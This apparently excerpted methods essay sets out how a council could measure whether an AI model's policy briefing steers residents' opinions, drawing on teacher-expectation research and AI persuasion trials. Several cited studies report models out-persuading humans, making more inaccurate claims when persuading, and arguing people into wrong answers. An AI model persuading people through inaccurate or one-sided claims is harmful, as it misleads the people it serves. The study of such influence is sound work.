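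The council therefore has to withhold the facts too, including the resident's initial opinion. The briefing then can't address the resident's circumstances, so it may not be the product the council meant to test. Withholding facts is even harder in a conversation. A resident who mentions driving a parent to hospital twice a week has given the model grounds for a forecast by the second message. Drug trials have a similar problem when side effects reveal who is taking the drug. One check is to ask the author to guess the sealed prediction after finishing the briefing. If the guesses are right much more often than expected by chance, the firewall has failed.

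A model from another developer is a better author for the briefing than a second copy of the model being tested, though two models trained on much the same text may still share biases.

### The same confusion in schools

Teachers predict how their pupils will do and then teach them, so education researchers have had to separate foresight from influence for decades. The most famous attempt, reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968), in effect assigned forecasts to pupils. In 1965 the researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a new test had identified children about to spurt in intellectual growth. The test was an ordinary intelligence test under an invented name, and the researchers had picked the children at random. After a year the 65 named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, compared with 8.4 for 255 others.

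The difference was concentrated among the youngest children. Named children gained 15.4 points more than their classmates in first grade and 9.5 more in second grade, but the gap never exceeded 3.4 points between third and sixth grade. Only seven of the named children were first-graders. In *Teacher Expectations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim (2007) points to five named children with scores that are hard to believe, including one who went from 17 to 110. Without those five, the overall difference disappears. In a footnote, Rosenthal and Jacobson described preliminary results from two Midwestern schools, where the named children had no advantage in total IQ. The boys benefited in reasoning at those schools, whereas the girls had at the original school.

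Still, the effect on outcomes other than IQ is hard to dismiss. About a third of the later experiments on expectations found a significant effect, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance alone.

These experiments show that a planted expectation can fulfil itself, but not how much of a real teacher's predictive success comes about that way. To estimate that, researchers record teachers' expectations early in the year and test whether they predict later achievement after controlling for past results, motivation and background. Across such studies, Jussim attributes two thirds to three quarters of the link between expectations and achievement to accuracy, and the rest to self-fulfilment. Accuracy here means agreement between expectations and achievement that the teacher's belief did not cause, which is close to the definition of foresight.

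For grades, accuracy accounts for only about half of the link, probably because teachers award the grades themselves and their expectations affect their marking. A briefing trial can have the same problem if the model under test interviews residents about their final view or decides whether a free-text answer counts as support. Someone else should score the answers, or residents should tick a box.

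In his *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), Jussim concludes more broadly that people's expectations of one another mostly reflect social reality and do little to cause it. Commentaries published alongside it raise several objections. In *A close consideration of effect sizes reviewed by Jussim (2012)*, Trafimow and Raut (2017) argue that the size of an effect often depends on the experiment's design, and that comparisons must correct for unreliable measures, which make relationships look weaker than they are. *Perceptions versus interpretations, and domains for self-fulfilling prophesies* (2017) suggests that expectations may be much more powerful with young children and people with fragile egos. Jussim had already allowed for some of this, reporting that some of the largest effects occur among pupils who face stigma or have a history of low achievement.

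*Choosing the right level of analysis* (2017), a paper on stereotypes, calls Jussim's conclusion premature because shared beliefs can shape society through collective action. This objection matters most for a council. Thirty teachers who misjudge pupils will err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel, but one model that briefs a whole city may push everyone the same way. An effect of 3 percentage points, though negligible for any one resident, would change 3,000 opinions in a city of 100,000.

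Jussim's proportions also do not carry over to language models. A teacher sees a pupil nearly every day and so has many chances to form accurate expectations. A model may know only a few facts about a resident while supplying most of what that resident reads on the subject, so influence could easily be a larger share than accuracy.

### The future-teacher placebo test

Studies of teachers' real expectations can control statistically only for what someone has measured, and adding more pupils doesn't fix this. If a teacher expects more of a girl after noticing that she has started reading at home, and researchers haven't measured that reading, her later progress will look like the teacher's influence.

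Economists have since found better comparisons. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, used cases where two teachers disagreed about the same tenth-grade student. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.12, meaning that a 10% higher expectation raises the student's chance of completing college by about 1.2%. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used North Carolina school records of pupils' test scores and their teachers' ratings of them on a four-level scale. With no controls for ability, a rating one level higher went with a score 0.837 standard deviations higher. To isolate the teachers' effect, they estimated how optimistic each teacher was about pupils in other years, adjusting for those pupils' characteristics, and then compared the same child's results under more and less optimistic teachers. They estimate that one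 extra level of expectation raises scores by 0.067 standard deviations. The teachers gave their ratings just after the test, before they saw the scores, so the ratings are only a proxy for their expectations during the year.

The placebo test checks the method on a case where the answer should be zero, since next year's teacher can't have affected this year's score. An ordinary regression with a full set of controls gave next year's teacher an apparent effect of 0.070. The same kind of regression put the present teacher's effect at 0.074, which is very near Hill and Jones's final answer and would have seemed to confirm it without the placebo test. A cruder measure of teachers' optimism gave next year's teacher an even larger apparent effect, 0.093, while Hill and Jones's main method gave 0.008.

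A council could use this test on records from ordinary consultations, where nobody assigned forecasts at random. Suppose several models brief residents on a series of questions. The council estimates how readily each model predicts support, using data from other residents and questions. It then checks whether residents' views in the spring correlate with the leaning of the model that will brief them in the autumn, which has not yet briefed anyone. A correlation would mean that something other than influence links the models to the residents. For example, the districts that already like the charge may all have signed up for the same service. The method would then also overstate the influence of the model that briefed residents in the spring.

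A new version of the model that wrote the spring briefings would be a poor placebo if it shares its predecessor's opinions. Residents whom the old version had persuaded would then agree with the new version's forecasts, and the new version would seem to have foresight. A model from an unrelated developer is less likely to cause this problem.

### Forecasts that authors ignore or obey

An author who doesn't believe the assigned forecast may ignore it when writing the briefing. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) compared 18 experiments on teachers' expectations and found that the effect of a false forecast on pupils' IQ depended on how long teachers had known the pupils before hearing it.

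| Earlier contact | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 |
| One week | 3 | 0.26 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.32 is equivalent to 58% of the named children scoring above the median, compared with 42% of the others. In one experiment that began after months of contact, 61% of the teachers said the test information hadn't led them to expect any improvement. Raudenbush notes that the researchers who kept early contact short also tended to make their false information more convincing in other ways, which may explain some of the pattern.

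A model with a detailed profile of a resident may have good reason to discount a false forecast, such as one that a cycling campaigner who petitioned for the charge will oppose it. A match rate of 50% would then show only that the forecast wasn't credible. To check for this, the council can ask the model afterwards what it expected the resident to conclude. The council can also limit the trial to residents whose sealed probability of support was between, say, 40% and 60%, so that either forecast is plausible, although the result will then apply only to undecided people.

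The disagreements that Papageorge and colleagues used suggest another solution. The council could collect forecasts from two models, find the residents on whom the forecasts differ, and toss a coin to decide which forecast the author sees. Each forecast should be believable because a model actually made it, and the council wouldn't have to lie to the author about its source.

The opposite danger is that an assigned forecast leads to more steering than a real one would. Jussim reports that false expectations planted by researchers had larger effects than the ones teachers formed for themselves, with a correlation of about 0.30 compared with standardised coefficients of 0.1 to 0.2. This is probably because real expectations are often accurate, so there is less for them to change. Similarly, a real forecast of support mostly concerns residents who would have supported the charge anyway, while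 a random one often concerns people who wouldn't. A 14-point difference therefore estimates how far a forecast can move the outcome, and the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. To measure that effect, the council should give some authors the real sealed predictions and compare the hit rate with the one behind the firewall.

An author might also take the forecast as a hint about what the council wants. Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966), in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, varied expectation and desire separately. They had 19 experimenters run a task meant to condition 60 women to use "I" and "we" more often. They led some experimenters to expect conditioning and others not to, and within each group led some to want it and others not to. Experimenters who both wanted and expected conditioning obtained it, but so did those who neither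 wanted nor expected it. The pattern is odd and the study was small, but it suggests that the effect of an expectation can depend on what the person hopes for. A briefing trial could use the same design, telling some authors that the council would welcome the forecast outcome and others that the council would regret it. If the forecast affects the briefing only when authors are told the council would welcome the outcome, they are responding to what the council wants rather than to the prediction itself.

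Once the final answers are in, the experimenter should tell any human authors whether the forecast they worked from was invented. The experimenter should also tell residents that a coin toss may have slanted what they read, and give them a briefing written under the opposite forecast. If the council is actually considering the charge, it should ask residents again before counting their views in its real consultation.

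## Comparing with briefings written by people

Assigning forecasts can't reveal a slant that appears in the model's briefings regardless of its forecast. To detect such a slant, the council needs a *comparison briefing* on the same question by a human author. It tosses a coin to decide which briefing each resident reads, then scores the same sealed predictions in both groups. In the earlier example, the hit rate was 80% among the model's readers and 66% among the human author's, so content influence was 14 points.

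This drop shows that the model's accuracy depended partly on its own text, but it doesn't explain why. The human briefing may steer residents less or teach them less, or the model may have been predicting the views of people who read its own briefing. Conditional forecasts address the last possibility. To check the teaching explanation, the council can give residents a factual quiz after their final answers, using questions that neither the model nor the human writer wrote. If residents who read the model's briefing score no higher than the others, better teaching probably doesn't explain the 14-point drop.

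The council can't use residents' opinions to infer what they learned, because knowledge and opinion don't always change together. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave some people a news article and others a version that had gone through 100 rounds of AI rewriting. Readers of the rewritten version scored 1.69 out of 4 on factual recall, compared with 3.49 for readers of the original, but the two groups' support for the project in the article did not differ significantly.

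Another group should read something unrelated to the charge. Without this group, equal support after both briefings could mean either that neither briefing changes opinions or that both shift them the same way.

### What to match

If the model writes six pages and the human author writes two, the model's readers may change their minds simply because they read more. The council should give both authors the same commission, with the same page limit, reading level and instruction to cover both sides, and give all residents the same time to read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) controlled its texts more tightly by editing each excerpt from published articles about AI into two versions, one describing AI in human terms and one not, while keeping the substance the same. The council could similarly give both authors the same fact sheet, so that the briefings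 differ only in selection, order and wording.

A fact-checker should correct errors in both texts before residents see them and keep a record of the errors, since a model that makes more mistakes in one direction has a slant. The council can ask for balanced texts, but it should count the arguments on each side and report the result rather than edit the texts to make them equally balanced. A model that favours the charge may influence readers mainly by giving more space to the arguments for it, and editing would remove this effect, which the trial is meant to measure.

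The model's briefing and the human's must also be in the same format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. If residents chat with the model but read the human's briefing on paper, the effect of conversation will be counted as the model's influence.

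### Debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders, and it shows how much can depend on length and speed. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points, and the AI's lead over the humans.

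| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. (The last row uses only AI conversations from the coached debaters' own experiment. On that basis,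 the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' length and speed. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily to bring its running average closer to the debaters'. The limited version wrote 55 words per reply with a 92-second delay, and its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

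The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The number of claims is therefore a plausible explanation for the AI's lead, but length, speed and claims changed together, so the experiment can't show which closed the gap. Length was also matched only per message. The restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI still wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280.

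In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect, originally 7.3, was no longer detectable. The council should therefore decide in advance how long to wait before asking for the final answer, since content influence may be several times larger after ten minutes than after some months.

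### More claims, more errors

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that models persuaded more when they made more claims. They randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than simply asking them to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

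The extra claims were less reliable. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information strategy, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product, because telling one model to make things up did not significantly increase its persuasiveness. But if the council only counts claims, it may match ten accurate claims by a person with ten by a model, three of them inaccurate.

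An information-heavy strategy doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found no overall benefit. The instruction made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, with an effect of 12.7 percentage points compared with 17.1 under a plain instruction to persuade.

In all these experiments the AI had instructions to persuade, which a council would not give the author of a briefing. The results therefore help identify what to match, but they don't estimate the influence of a briefing that tries to be fair. Thirty claims that all favour the charge should move opinion much more than fifteen on each side. A model's speed also matters less in a written briefing, because a human author with a week to write can fit as many facts into two pages as the model can.

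### Does matching remove the influence itself?

Suppose the difference in effect between the model's briefing and the human's disappears once both contain the same number of claims. Whether matching them removed a confounder or part of the model's influence depends on the council's question. If the council wants to know what will happen when residents consult the model in ordinary use, the number of claims is part of the influence, because residents will get all of them. If it wants to know whether the model's choice of arguments favours its own forecast, the number of claims is a confounder, because a human who wrote as much might have had the same effect.

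The council can answer both questions with a third briefing, written by the model but limited to the human briefing's length and number of claims. If the hit rates are 80% for the full version, 72% for the limited one and 66% for the human briefing, then 8 points of the 14-point gap come from volume and 6 from other differences. In Hackenburg and colleagues' debate experiment, the restriction accounts for 4.2 points of the gap and other differences for almost nothing.

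The split could be different if the council lengthened the human briefing instead, because one author's extra page might add new arguments while the other's is padding. With a long and a short briefing from both the human and the model, the council can check whether length has the same effect for each.

### The same facts with a different emphasis

Two briefings can contain the same facts and still leave readers with different opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which was told to use only the material on the page and to emphasise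 either the benefits or the harms. A control group saw only the search results.

On a six-point scale, the summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so reading time doesn't explain the difference. The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were weaker. The summaries of harms changed both, but the summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

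Everyone had access to the facts, but a summary repeated some of them and displayed them prominently. Giving both authors the same fact sheet would therefore not prevent content influence, but it would rule out the explanation that one author knew more. Xu and colleagues asked for one-sided summaries and had no human-written ones, so their trial shows what emphasis can do but not whether models slant their summaries more than people would. The council could test this by having both authors summarise the same twelve sources without telling them which side to emphasise.

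### Why earlier trials found no difference

Several earlier trials found that AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared short messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with messages by ordinary people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human messages was significant. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average advantage for AI of 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies.

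Later results differ partly because the models changed. Bai and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2022, and Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people taking a quiz more effectively than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade. This held both when it argued for the right answer, which raised quiz takers' accuracy, and when it argued for the wrong one, which lowered it. The advantage varied between models and shrank over repeated interactions.

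Format matters at least as much. Bai and colleagues compared one text with another, while most of the larger AI advantages come from live conversations. Hölbling and colleagues analysed AI model, format and topic together to separate their effects, and found that AI did much worse against human persuaders in single messages than in conversations. But they had only 12 estimates for a statistical model with several variables, and they warn that it may fit noise.

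Chen and colleagues found that chatting with one of four models from 2025 raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for reduced college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A similar earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chat included 614 words from the model. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between adverts and chatbots, but it doesn't show that the models' arguments were better than the video's.

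*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studies text that is closer to a written briefing. People in Britain wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal. A model then wrote another paragraph from their bullet points, and they could edit it. In the persuasion experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading such paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the ones the same people wrote themselves. This advantage is much smaller than the AI's advantage in the live debates, as one would expect if much of the AI's lead there came from how fast it produced text.

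Röttger and colleagues also compared pairs by how much readers' impressions of the two paragraphs and their writers differed. The AI-assisted text had no significant advantage when the impressions were similar, but a 2.87-point advantage when they differed greatly. They take this as a sign that distortion makes AI writing more persuasive. But they also found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own writing was weak, so the AI may instead have been persuasive in those pairs mainly because it replaced a poor paragraph with a competent one. If so, a council that pays professional authors would find a smaller gap.

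### One author is not enough

With only one human author, the trial compares the model with that person. If another competent author would have produced a hit rate of 74% instead of 66%, content influence would have been 6 points instead of 14. More readers don't solve this problem. If authors' hit rates have a standard deviation of τ, and k authors write for n readers in total, the standard error of the human group's hit rate is roughly

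√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average hit rate. Suppose that τ is 6 points, p is 66% and n is 1,500. With one author the standard error is 6.1 points, almost all of it due to the choice of author. With 16 authors it is 1.9 points. The council needs several drafts from the model for the same reason.

In the debate experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual persuaders. These differences were small, and none of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average. But the differences between types of human were large, with the AI's lead over random online workers about twice its lead over coached debaters. A figure for content influence therefore means little unless the trial also reports how the human authors were chosen and paid.

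A weak comparison text can have no effect at all. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future scenario. One experiment (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, and another (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the AI system's effect on policy attitudes in standard deviations.

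| Topic | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The two columns also show how the expert's story compared with unrelated writing. On science funding, people who read the story were 0.06 standard deviations less supportive than people who had written about unrelated topics such as celebrities (0.10 − 0.16), so the AI's advantage over the story is weak evidence that it out-persuades experts. On satellites, the expert's story did better than unrelated writing by 0.13 standard deviations, and the AI's advantage over it was still large. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that they used only one expert story per experiment and did not separate the effect of personalisation from that of co-writing. A council that compares a personalised chat with a standard leaflet would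 have the same problem.

### When no difference means no influence

Suppose the hit rate is 71% among people who read the model's briefings and 66% among people who read the human-written ones, with 200 residents in each group. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model has no influence. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +13 points, which includes an influence nearly as large as the 14 points in the original example.

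An *equivalence test* instead shows whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, the researcher first states the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. For the usual 5% error rate, the researcher should use a 90% interval, because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.

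*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) reports both outcomes, using an equivalence margin of 0.20 on a five-point scale. Credibility ratings for AI-generated and human-written news differed by 0.01, with a 90% interval from about −0.11 to 0.09, so the ratings were equivalent within that margin. Intended future reading differed by 0.15 between AI-generated and AI-assisted news. This difference wasn't significant either, but its interval extended to about 0.36, so the test could not establish equivalence.

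This makes the earlier findings of parity look less secure. In Bai and colleagues' smoking experiment, the 90% interval for the AI's advantage over human messages runs from about −1.3 to 1.8 points. That is within a margin of 2 points, but the human messages' effect was 3.4 points, so the AI's effect could have been about 50% larger. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were statistically equivalent within a margin of 2 points, but not within 1 point.

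The margin should depend on the decision at hand, as Shao and colleagues argue. If the council expects a close result, a margin of 5 points is too wide, since a shift of 3 points could reverse the outcome. But narrower margins require larger samples. With a hit rate of 66% and no true difference, the council would need about 1,540 residents per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, and about 4,270 per group for 3 points.

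The council should test the mean shift in support as well as the hit rate. Even if the briefings pass both tests, an average effect of zero can hide individual effects that cancel out, as Shao and colleagues warn. There may be an example in Bai and colleagues' data. In an exploratory analysis, the AI's messages had about 3 points more effect on someone whose support for a policy started at 80 than on someone whose support started at 20. The human messages showed no such pattern, although the average effects were similar. The council should therefore compare the briefings separately among residents who began in favour and those who began opposed.

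### Human authors who use AI

A comparison briefing is of little use if its author had a model write it. If a share c of the human briefings are in effect the model's work, the trial will measure only a fraction (1 − c) of the true difference. With 30% of them contaminated, 14 points of content influence would appear as about 10. Contamination could also let the briefings pass an equivalence test when the model does influence its readers.

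Asking people to revise the model's draft thoroughly is unlikely to help. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. Warning another group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Drafting with a different company's model is not a safe alternative either, since different models may influence readers in similar ways.

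Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their debates and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. An author who spends a week researching a briefing is harder to supervise. The council could give authors a folder of sources and have them write in a room without internet access, or it could use briefings published before chatbots became common. Those older briefings would be written without AI but would miss recent evidence, so the model they are compared with should work from sources of the same date. In either case, residents shouldn't learn who wrote their briefing, even though Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that labeling messages this way didn't make them less persuasive.

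## Hiding who wrote the briefing

Residents who know that a model wrote their briefing may trust it more or less than they would trust the same words from a person. The middle term of the equation, A(M,0) − A(H,0), would then include their opinion of the author as well as the effect of the text. To measure the two separately, the council can vary both the real author and the author it names. It tells half the readers of each text that a model wrote it and the other half that a person did. Suppose that these shares end up supporting the charge:

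| | Told "a model wrote this" | Told "a person wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text | 67% | 73% |
| Human's text | 49% | 51% |

Everyone in a column was told the same thing about the author, so the difference between the rows in that column is the effect of the text. It is 18 points in the first column and 22 in the second, an average of 20. The difference between the columns in each row is the effect of the label. The AI label lowers the result by 6 points for the model's text and 2 points for the human's. The interaction is the difference between the two text effects, 18 − 22 = −4 points, which means the AI label lowers the result for the model's text by 4 points more than for the human's. If the council had used only true labels, it would have seen only the 67% and the 51%, and the 16-point gap would have combined the effects of the text and the label.

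Interactions are hard to detect. A study would need about 180 residents to detect the 20-point text effect four times out of five, but about 18,000 to detect the 4-point interaction as often.

Half the labels in this design are false, which a council may not be willing to accept. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) avoids false labels by varying whether people learn the true author. Its participants edited scientific abstracts, and learning that AI had written one made them only marginally less confident in it. A council using this version can still compare the two texts among readers who aren't told who wrote them, but it can't learn how people respond to the model's text when they believe a person wrote it.

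### What labels do

In 2024, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and varied only the label. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Most people believed the label (94.6% of those told it was AI and 89.3% of those told it was a person), but it had no significant effect on their attitudes. The shift was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger.

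GPT-4o wrote every message, so the study covers only the top row of the table. It can't show whether human-written text would have been more or less persuasive, or whether the label would have mattered more for that text. Both labels also included the word "expert", which may have offset some distrust of AI.

Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, filled in all four cells. They gave 366 people in eleven countries a blog post about a research paper, written by either researchers or GPT-4, and varied the stated author separately. Readers rated its quality from 0 to 4. Their regression implies roughly these averages:

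| | Told AI | Told human |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 2.91 | 2.77 |
| Human text | 2.91 | 2.97 |

Readers who thought a person had written the text they read rated the AI text 0.20 points lower than the human text, while readers who thought AI had written it rated the two about the same. Keenan and colleagues conclude that disclosure removes the penalty for using AI, but the evidence is weak. The interaction was 0.205 with a standard error of 0.134, and only one of their five quality measures showed an interaction significant at the 5% level. Their AI label also included a statement that researchers had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it, which may have reassured readers. Quality ratings also don't measure whether a briefing changes opinions, since a resident can find it badly written and still change sides because of it.

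Two similar conversation trials reached different results on whether labels matter. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Belief fell by similar amounts whether the researchers had described the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert". But only 45% of the "expert" group later described the chatbot in terms that clearly meant a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

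*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that after a chat about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, people's confidence in it fell by 7 points if they thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 if they thought they were talking to a person. However, the second figure is based on about 180 people and leaves out another 87 who doubted that they had talked to a person, and such sceptics may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average fall would have been about 9 points, fairly close to the 7 under the AI label. That is a worst case, since the excluded people had started with similar beliefs to the rest.

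Readers' opinions of an author seem to change more easily than their opinions on an issue. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 readers in Japan rate the author of a text before and after being told what share of it AI had supposedly written. Ratings of trustworthiness, competence and likability fell further as the stated share rose, although AI had written all the texts. Repeating the questions immediately after the disclosure may have suggested to readers that they should change their answers. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers saw an authorship label just before a short story. The label's average effect was near zero, and 14% of readers couldn't recall it afterwards. But readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such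 reluctance.

Most trials find that labels have little effect on attitudes overall, but Gallegos and colleagues found that older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. A label could therefore matter to some residents, which is a good reason to hide who wrote the briefing.

### Why a warning differs from a label

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about ChatGPT's political bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and GPT-4.1 tried to correct it over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), from 1.20 to 0.86 points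 on a scale from 0 to 4. A milder version reduced it by 23%.

Unlike the AI label, which only identifies the author, the warning gives readers a reason to discount arguments on one side. Another group read only a general notice that models can have biases which AI companies try to correct. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. Even so, nearly three quarters of the effect remained, so a warning is a poor substitute for a fair briefing.

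Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label and a warning in a trial where 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with an AI label, and 6.3 with the warning, which added the bot's instructions to the label, including one to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The label probably did nothing because people already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98% to 99% of every group said afterwards.

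The council has to be careful with its consent form for the same reason. If the form mentions a test of whether AI manipulates voters, it will work as a warning, and residents may resist a briefing that would have persuaded them in ordinary use. The council can instead tell everyone, truthfully, that a person or an AI may have written what they read, and reveal the author at the end.

### Checking whether readers can tell

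Leaving off the label doesn't stop residents from guessing who wrote the briefing. When Gallegos and colleagues gave people no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The council should ask residents to guess and check whether they do better than chance.

Researchers running drug trials ask patients a similar question and summarise the answers in a *blinding index*. One such index, the Bang index, is calculated separately for each group. It is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people in the group, including those who are unsure. It is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. For the unlabelled group above, it is 0.31 − 0.39 = −0.08. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding.

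In He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans, had made the first assessment of a heart scan. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the counts:

| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure |
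|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 |

The Bang index is (557 − 427)/1,740 = 0.07 for the AI's assessments and (573 − 418)/1,755 = 0.09 for the sonographers', which looks like good blinding. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler index, the share who guess "AI" in one group minus the share who do so in the other. Leaving out the unsure answers, this is 57% − 42%, or 0.14 using unrounded percentages, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.19. This result is less reassuring, because it means the cardiologists could tell the two apart slightly better than chance.

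The simple index suits a briefing trial better because only a difference in beliefs between the groups can bias the comparison. Suppose that 60% of the model's readers and 58% of the human author's readers guess that a model wrote their briefing. The simple index is 0.02 because the groups hold nearly the same beliefs. The Bang index would be 0.20 for the model's readers and −0.16 for the human author's readers, which could look like a problem.

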